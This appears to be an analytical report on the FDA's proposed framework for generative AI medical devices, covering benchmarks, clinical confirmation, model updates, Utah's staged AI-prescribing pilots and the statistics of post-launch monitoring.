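| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, a complete list of possible causes, and not settling too early | The patient writes only "I feel dizzy" |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | The patient gives a temperature without a unit |
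| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording and automation bias | The patient reads poorly |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, the order of facts and long conversations | The patient lists the same symptoms in another order |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels | The patient writes in a regional dialect |
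| Agents | Safe action over several steps | Planning, noticing faulty tools, and asking a human before an irreversible step | The app's booking tool returns an error |

These elements cover much of what exam questions leave out. Tests of information gathering could identify models that do well on complete cases but poorly in conversation, and robustness tests could identify those whose answers change with the order of the facts. Counting needless refusals is also useful because they may lead patients to use general chatbots instead.

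Subgroup performance and communication are harder to test this way. Comparing subgroups requires many cases from each group, as in the message system example. Software can measure reading level and clinicians can grade tone, but only testing with real users can show whether patients understand the advice and act on it.

The FDA would expect companies to set their methods and pass marks in advance and to base grading rubrics on guidelines or expert validation. Graders, including language models, should be independent of both the company and the developer of the model being tested. Independence would reduce models' bias towards their own answers, but clinicians would still have to grade a sample to catch errors that different models share.

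Lenz raises a more basic problem with the pass marks. A device company normally derives them from its design requirements, and the FDA does not explain how to write such requirements for a product with varied outputs. A company that makes a glucose meter can specify how far a reading may be from the true value. The makers of the symptom app would first have to make judgments that no benchmark can settle, such as how many missed heart attacks are acceptable and how many unnecessary hospital visits to allow in order to prevent one more miss.

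#### Who should run the tests

The FDA recognises that public benchmarks suffer from contamination, saturation (when nearly every model scores close to the maximum) and unrepresentative cases. It therefore asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret test sets, run parts of the assessment or supply expert graders. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA cites two existing programmes as possible analogues, one that accredits testing laboratories and one that qualifies tools for developing devices.

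Innolitics welcomes the prospect of a common exam because reviewers could compare products directly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants tests that match each product's intended use, and wants industry and standards bodies to help write them. But companies would tune their products to a common exam, and a company that writes its own test may choose cases its product handles well.

A mix of shared tests and company tests seems better than either alone. Every product that advises patients on urgency should recognise a heart attack or suicidal thoughts, so it makes sense to test all such products on the same secret set of emergencies. The company could supply tests of its product's particular task, with independent grading. Reviewers would also need results for each element, because a new version can improve on one and decline on another, as GPT-5.5 did on KlinikeBench.

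### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks cannot fully show how a device performs with real users and patients, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five forms and says not every device would need a prospective study.

| Form | What the symptom app's maker would do | A problem it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the app on messages from past patients | Errors on untidy, incomplete messages | Questions that nobody asked the patient at the time |
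| Silent running ("shadow deployment") | Run the app beside a nurse telephone line and hide its advice | Faulty data connections and too many alarms | How patients respond to the advice |
| Standardized patients | Have trained actors use the app | Poor questioning | Facts that real patients forget or leave out |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge the app's advice on real cases | Unsafe or impractical advice | Facts missing from the record |
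| Prospective study | Give the advice to patients and follow them up | Patients who ignore good advice or follow bad advice | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

In a retrospective evaluation, a company could also add synthetic cases where real data are scarce. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks how to account for differences between synthetic and real data. This question matters because simulated users did much better than real ones in the British trial.

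Innolitics orders the five forms from least to most rigorous, with patient exposure rising along the way, but a later form does not necessarily detect the problems that an earlier one would. Silent running revealed within a few months that the Toronto kidney model failed on a new image format, which tests with actors could not have shown. Adjudication is fourth on the list, yet in Nigeria it gave a much more favourable result when the physicians had only read the notes than when they had met the patients. A company should choose the form that can detect the likely failure, and may need more than one.

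The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when silent running would be enough. The request is reasonable because published silent trials differ so much in their methods. Silent running alone could not be enough for the symptom app, because the app only works if patients act on its advice.

None of the first four forms necessarily measures what people achieve with a device. The FDA notes that it may sometimes be right to test the clinician and the AI together. Testing them together would have made a large difference in the early American trial, where GPT-4 alone did far better than the physicians who used it. For products that advise the public, the equivalent would be a study with untrained participants, like the British one. Such a study could be done before any prospective study, at no risk to patients.

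### The comparator and the number of cases

An open-ended answer often has no single correct version, so the FDA asks what to compare it with. The options include a clinical reference standard, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist review or no care.

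The choice of comparison can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the symptom app agrees with an expert panel on the right level of care in 70% of cases, a typical doctor agrees in 75%, and patients deciding alone agree in 45%. The app would fail a comparison with the doctor but easily pass one with the patients. If half of its users would otherwise have called a doctor and the rest would have decided alone, the fair comparison would be 60%, which the app beats. But if the app then drew in more people who would have called a doctor, the comparison would become less favourable even though the software hadn't changed.

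Innolitics favours comparing generated text against clinicians. This is practical, but clinicians do not always agree, as the two groups in Nigeria showed. The median clinician is also a modest standard for a hospital whose doctors are better than the median. Comparison with existing care is the right test of benefit, as long as the company shows what users would have done without the device and reports missed emergencies separately from harmless disagreements.

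The FDA says that confirmation studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks how to determine their sample size. Lenz regards the five forms as reasonable and expects sample size and statistics to be the hard part. This is harder for products with broad uses. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of conversations, a company needs about 300 conversations with no serious errors. Showing the same for each of 20 common complaints takes about 6,000. A company can reduce this number by narrowing the intended use.

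Innolitics, which prepares FDA applications, proposes saving clinicians' time by having them grade about 1,000 of 10,000 reports and having a language model, validated on those, grade the rest. The weakness is that 1,000 reports may contain too few errors to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. If 2% of the reports contain a serious error, the 1,000 include only about 20. A model that catches 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If it then correctly flagged 144 errors in the other 9,000 reports, the true number there could be from about 160 to 250. Having clinicians grade more reports, especially of the kinds most likely to contain errors, could narrow this range.

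### The foundation model master file

A company that builds on another firm's model usually cannot tell the FDA what data went into it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, based on a programme it already runs for devices. The model's developer would send information directly to the FDA, which would keep it confidential. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application without seeing it.

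Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to the gel capsule around a drug. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with the drug company, but the FDA needs to know the ingredients.

According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, benchmark results for subgroups, guardrails, audit logs and commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorize the model for any use. The maker of the symptom app would still have to prove that the whole app, with its prompt and interface, is safe and effective for its patients. For example, the file might record that the model handles Spanish less well than English, but the app's maker would have to measure how many emergencies the app misses in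 Spanish.

The file could help with contamination, because reviewers could ask whether the training data included a company's test cases. It could also mean that dozens of companies no longer have to guess at the same facts. But hospitals could not read it, so they would learn nothing more about the training data.

The main uncertainty is whether developers will participate. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks that disclosure could help a developer attract device makers as customers, which may be true of a firm that specialises in medicine. A developer whose customers are mostly in other industries has less to gain from documenting its model's medical failures, unless large device makers refuse to buy a model without a file.

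### The comparison with licensing a doctor

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and models it loosely on how physicians qualify. It reasons that a device with open-ended inputs can't be tested on every possible case, just as doctors aren't tested on every situation they might meet. Crowell & Moring likens the benchmarks to board exams and clinical confirmation to supervised practice. Researchers had already developed the idea, and Innolitics reports that the FDA cites a 2026 *JAMA* licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, as well as articles by Patel and Blumenthal and by Freyer and colleagues.

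The comparison works better for supervised practice than for exams. A medical graduate who passes a licensing exam can almost certainly recognise a low laboratory value, which Llama 2 Chat usually could not do. Passing an exam is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejects the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It would rather the FDA test tasks such as gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when to escalate. Several of the FDA's ten elements closely match these tasks, so the disagreement is partly about vocabulary. But the word could still do harm if a company advertised its app as "competent" after it passed tests on a narrow set of medical complaints. Lenz objects that device makers already verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it meets users'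 needs, so new names for these steps may cause confusion.

The comparison also raises a question of legal authority, because in the United States the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. In Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Arnold & Porter considers it an open question whether the framework would need new legislation. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes. This seems right for benchmarks and clinical confirmation, since the FDA already reviews software tests and clinical studies. The doubts about the FDA's authority are stronger for a device that diagnoses and prescribes by itself.

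### The public comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented.

Industry has mostly asked the FDA to keep its existing approach. In an earlier round of comments, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had what it needed to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). In 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, took a middle position, accepting the grid as a guide to risk and evidence but not as a new way to classify devices, because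 the law already governs classification.

Clinicians' groups are more concerned with who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider organisations want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In June, its members adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Under such policies, doctors would want a say in any product at the autonomous end of the grid.

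The National Health Council, a patient group, warned the FDA in 2025 that insufficient validation or poorly defined rules for how people and AI work together could create new safety risks. The concern about how people and AI work together supports testing clinicians and devices together, which the FDA has so far raised only as a possibility.

The providers' argument is strongest for the ten benchmark elements, because a company can run thousands of test conversations and correct its prompt, and a small clinic cannot. The argument is weaker for the last steps before use, because the company cannot see whether a clinic's medication lists are out of date or its nurses are too busy to answer the flags. Someone at the clinic would have to check these things even if the FDA put the whole burden of proof on developers.

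## Model updates, staged release and monitoring

Test results apply to one version of a configured system and to the patients in the test, so they can go out of date when either changes.

A new model can be better on average and still worse at one part of the job, as happened on KlinikeBench with the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Prompt edits are easier to overlook because they look like routine administrative changes. If nurses ask for shorter summaries and someone adds "use at most ten words" to the prompt, the model may start leaving out allergies.

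A system's performance can also decline when the system itself hasn't changed. For example, a system might flag 95% of urgent messages in English and 85% in Spanish. If a neighbouring clinic closes and the share of Spanish messages rises from 10% to 40%, overall sensitivity falls from 94% to 91%. Lenz points out that American quality rules for device makers require new verification when the design changes, so this kind of decline would not trigger it.

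### Pinning a version and testing its replacement

Version pinning means requesting a model by its exact identifier instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model. The hospital should also store the identifier with every output, so that it can find the affected patients if a version proves faulty. Pinning keeps only the model constant. The supplier may still change the filters around it and will eventually retire the old version. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the same version indefinitely, but the model's errors will remain and its medical knowledge will become outdated.

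The contract should therefore require notice of changes far enough ahead for the hospital to finish testing. If a hospital needs a week to rerun its tests and a month for a silent trial, two weeks' notice is of little use. The hospital also needs access to both versions while it tests.

The quickest check of a new version is to run it on a fixed set of cases that the old version has already been run on. Suppose a hospital has kept 200 urgent messages, of which the old version flagged 190. The new version flags 180, missing 14 that the old one flagged and flagging four that the old one missed. Because both versions were run on the same messages, the hospital can look only at the 18 on which they disagree. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The same totals from two different sets of messages would be weaker evidence of a difference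 (p = 0.06). Clinicians can then read the 14 new misses and look for a pattern.

The set also needs non-urgent messages, since a new version might catch more urgent ones simply by flagging more messages overall. The hospital has to add recent cases, because a fixed set cannot be used to detect a change in the patients. It also has to keep some cases hidden from the staff who edit the prompt.

### The model as software of unknown provenance

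IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, defines software of unknown provenance as either generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. A commercial general model fits the first description, and the device maker usually has no development records for it either.

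The standard allows such components, but the device maker must record each one's name, manufacturer and exact version, and plan how to evaluate upgrades, fixes and retirement. For software whose failure could injure someone, the maker must also specify what the component has to do and how well, and check the supplier's published list of known faults for anything dangerous.

These duties suit a database better than a language model. A database supplier can report that version 4.2 corrupts files above a certain size, but a language model's faults depend on the task and the wording, so no supplier can list them all. The device maker has to find the relevant ones through its own tests. The performance requirement is more useful, because a company could require the model to flag at least 95% of the urgent messages in its fixed set and apply the same requirement to every replacement.

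The maker can also limit what a faulty model can do. In the message system, a rule outside the model could send every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse, regardless of the model's output. UpDoc's fixed dosing rule provides a similar safeguard, which would remain in place if the company changed the language model.

### Changes that the FDA agrees to in advance

The maker of an authorized device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes covered by a predetermined change control plan do not need a new review. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The device has to stay within its intended use after the changes.

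A company that retrains its own model can describe the change fairly precisely, but one that builds on someone else's model may know only that a newer version will come. Its plan would in effect have to allow a switch to any new version that passes certain tests, so the plan's safety would depend on those tests. If they covered diagnosis but not the model's questions, a switch like the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could pass and make consultations worse.

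*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy arm, asked the FDA to support these plans. Lenz also thinks they could help, but says the agency may have to update its quality rules for products that change continuously.

### Utah's staged release

A system that has passed its tests can still be released to patients in stages. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health, a New York company, issues first prescriptions to adults with mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. The staged design would work the same way for a general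 model with a prompt.

For the first 100 patients in the Utah pilot, a physician approves each of the AI system's prescriptions before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) doesn't give the sample size, so the last row below uses an assumed sample of 20 cases a week.

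| Stage | Cases reviewed | Chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | 100 | 63% | 3% |
| Daily review afterwards | 400 | 98% | 0.75% |
| Weekly sample | 20 (assumed) | 18% in any one week | 14% from one week, 1% from 15 weeks |

The first stage protects patients best and reveals the least about the error rate. A system that made a dangerous mistake in one patient out of 100 would have better than a one-in-three chance of getting through it without making one. The second stage is much more informative, although its patients may already have the wrong cream by the time the physician reads the record. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes this stage as covering 500 patients. If those are in addition to the first 100, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.6%.)

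These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted mistakes are a reason to doubt that. A reviewer also cannot see what the app failed to ask. For example, doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy, but if a patient was pregnant and the app never asked, the record would look fine. A review of the prescription would also miss side effects that appear weeks later.

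Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That could mean up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients, and someone has to decide which are errors and how many are too many. ASCO AI in Oncology does not mention a pass mark for moving between stages.

#### Pass marks in Utah's other pilots

Utah did set pass marks for Legion, another company in its programme, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%, and then check random samples every month. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, so a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of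 passing. The mark would therefore stop most systems that are clearly too weak, but trivial and dangerous disagreements count equally towards it.

Doctronic, the first company in the programme, would not have met that mark. Its AI renews 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (Mello, 2026, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, or 97% after a second physician had looked at the cases (ICT&Health, *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*). They considered 69% of its referrals to a doctor appropriate and the rest overcautious. The rise from 91% to 97% shows how much an agreement rate depends on the physician. Physicians check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

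In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state answered that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports. That review addresses the concern about immediate danger but not the one about outdated treatment, because a physician who checks whether a renewal follows the rules is not examining the patient.

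The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A staged release is meant to make review less frequent, so the objection holds only if the occasional reviews aren't good enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so state approval doesn't settle whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

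### How quickly a weekly check finds a problem

Once a system is in general use, the hospital needs to know how long a problem could go unnoticed. Suppose a system advises 5,000 patients a week and normally makes a serious error in 1% of cases. Each week, reviewers check 100 random outputs and raise an alarm if they find four or more serious errors. At the normal error rate, they would raise a false alarm about once a year.

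An unannounced update then raises the error rate to 3%. The chance of an alarm in any one week is:

1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(100, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.35

The mean wait for an alarm is 1/0.35, or nearly three weeks. The update causes 100 extra errors a week (2% of 5,000), so the system makes about 280 extra errors on average before the alarm. There is a 5% chance that the reviewers would still have raised no alarm after seven weeks and 700 extra errors.

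| New error rate | Weekly chance of an alarm | Mean wait | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6% | 16 weeks | 390 |
| 2% | 14% | 7 weeks | 350 |
| 3% | 35% | 2.8 weeks | 280 |
| 5% | 74% | 1.3 weeks | 270 |
| 10% | 99% | 1 week | 450 |

A small rise in the serious error rate can do more damage than a larger one because it takes longer to detect. Reviewers who miss errors also delay detection. If they recognise only 80% of serious errors, a rise to 3% takes 4.6 weeks to detect on average, and about 450 extra errors occur in that time.

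The hospital can lower the alarm threshold to three errors, which cuts the mean wait to 1.7 weeks but produces about four false alarms a year. Checking 500 outputs a week, with an alarm at 11 errors, cuts the wait to 1.1 weeks and the extra errors to about 110, and produces fewer false alarms than the original scheme. At two minutes per output, this takes 17 hours of clinicians' time a week instead of three.

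A language model could check all 5,000 outputs more cheaply, even if it is a mediocre grader. The grader described earlier, which catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, would reject about 290 outputs in a normal week and 360 if the serious error rate rose to 3%. The normal count varies by about 17 from week to week, so the hospital would nearly always notice the rise within a week. This works only if the grader stays the same and does not share the new fault. If both models came from one supplier and changed on the same day, the count might not change.

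An alarm protects patients only if someone can act on it, so the hospital should decide beforehand who may switch the system off and how staff will work without it.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device reaches the market in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. It is already trying a version of this in TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot in which selected devices reach patients before authorization while their makers collect data.

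FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a pilot open to American manufacturers whose devices support outpatient treatment, under a clinician's supervision, of conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and anxiety. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible. The agency expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The pilot covers only care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards measured improvement in patients' health.

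Within those limits, the FDA may choose not to enforce the requirement for authorization before sale, the rules for investigational devices, and its rules on informed consent and ethics review. However, care providers who use a TEMPO device must obtain enhanced consent from patients, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

The FDA may ask applicants for data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and for reasons to expect a benefit. It also looks for performance goals, a plan for analysing patients' outcomes, and interim reports, for instance every six months. Manufacturers should eventually apply for authorization using the data they collect.

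The FDA announced the first participant in its digital device pilot on 22 July 2026. It had admitted four by 21 August (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*).

| Company | Device | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Gives patients and clinicians glucose data and AI insights, and helps to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
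| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps physicians and nurses adjust blood pressure medication |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for depression or anxiety by telephone, using an AI voice agent that a clinician oversees |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Smartphone app for adults with depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

FDA's notice about Dexcom, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses under study. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, and Limbic also excludes several conditions, according to MedTech Dive. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports criticism that the companies largely set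 these limits themselves.

TEMPO matters for general models because it may be the main way generative AI devices reach American patients with the FDA's knowledge. After the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI device. That appears to conflict with UpDoc's account of its own clearance, unless the FDA does not count a device as generative AI when its language model only handles the conversation.

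### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before launch

The best argument for the trade is that waiting also harms patients. ATA Action told the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. According to Pennic, that is often a six-month waiting list or no care at all. As in the Kenyan studies, poor access to care justifies choosing a realistic comparison but does not justify skipping the comparison.

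Supporters also argue that trials are too slow, and some faults do appear only in live use. Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, although in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this.

Others want more monitoring without necessarily accepting less evidence beforehand. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Companies have a reason to look less hard for errors, because reporting a rise may lose them sales or their place in the pilot.

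Judging from the monitoring example, the trade seems poor for faults that already exist at launch. Reviewers checked about 280 outputs on average before they noticed the 3% error rate. If they had instead checked 300 outputs in a silent trial and allowed the launch only if they found six or fewer serious errors, they would have had about an 80% chance of stopping a system with a 3% error rate and about a 3% chance of wrongly stopping one with a 1% rate. This check would have taken nearly the same work without exposing patients to the bad advice.

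Monitoring is still necessary to catch changes after launch, which no earlier test can cover. It works much better when few patients are using the system. If the system advised only 100 patients a week and reviewers checked every output, the rise to 3% would cause about six extra errors before the alarm, instead of 280. A limit on the number of patients, like the one in Utah's first two stages, makes it easier to accept uncertainty at launch. TEMPO limits the number of manufacturers, which is a weaker protection if one of them has many thousands of patients. A report every six months would be far too slow by itself, because at 5,000 patients a week the same rise would cause 2,600 extra errors in that time.

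#### Harms that monitoring finds too late

The trade is most reasonable for common mistakes that staff notice quickly and can correct, such as a badly worded letter. It fails for irreversible harm, because the alarm comes only after the harm has happened. If the 280 extra errors were missed heart attacks, finding them within three weeks would not justify the trade.

Reviewing a weekly sample of outputs is unlikely to catch rare harms quickly. If a model produces one output for each of 5,000 patients a week, and one output in 10,000 is fatal, a patient dies every two weeks on average. Reviewers who check 100 outputs a week would find a fatal one about once in 100 weeks, after about 50 deaths. Incident reports might reveal the pattern sooner if someone connects the deaths with the software.

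Harm confined to a small group also takes longer to notice. If 5% of patients speak Spanish and the error rate rises from 1% to 20% for them alone, the overall rate only doubles to about 2%, and an alarm would take more than seven weeks on average. Reviewing a separate sample of Spanish outputs would find the problem much faster.

Harms are hardest to detect when they are also common without the product, which is a particular problem for the mental health products in TEMPO. Some people with depression get worse under any treatment. If 10% would deteriorate without an app and 12% do with it, nobody could tell from a single patient's record that the app was to blame. Detecting the difference would take about 3,800 patients in each of two groups, with and without the app. Average improvement among users would not help much either, because many people seek treatment when they feel at their worst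 and would have improved somewhat anyway. The FDA asks TEMPO companies for performance goals, but a company can meet these without a comparison group. Introducing the app in stages, with clinics starting in random order, could provide one.
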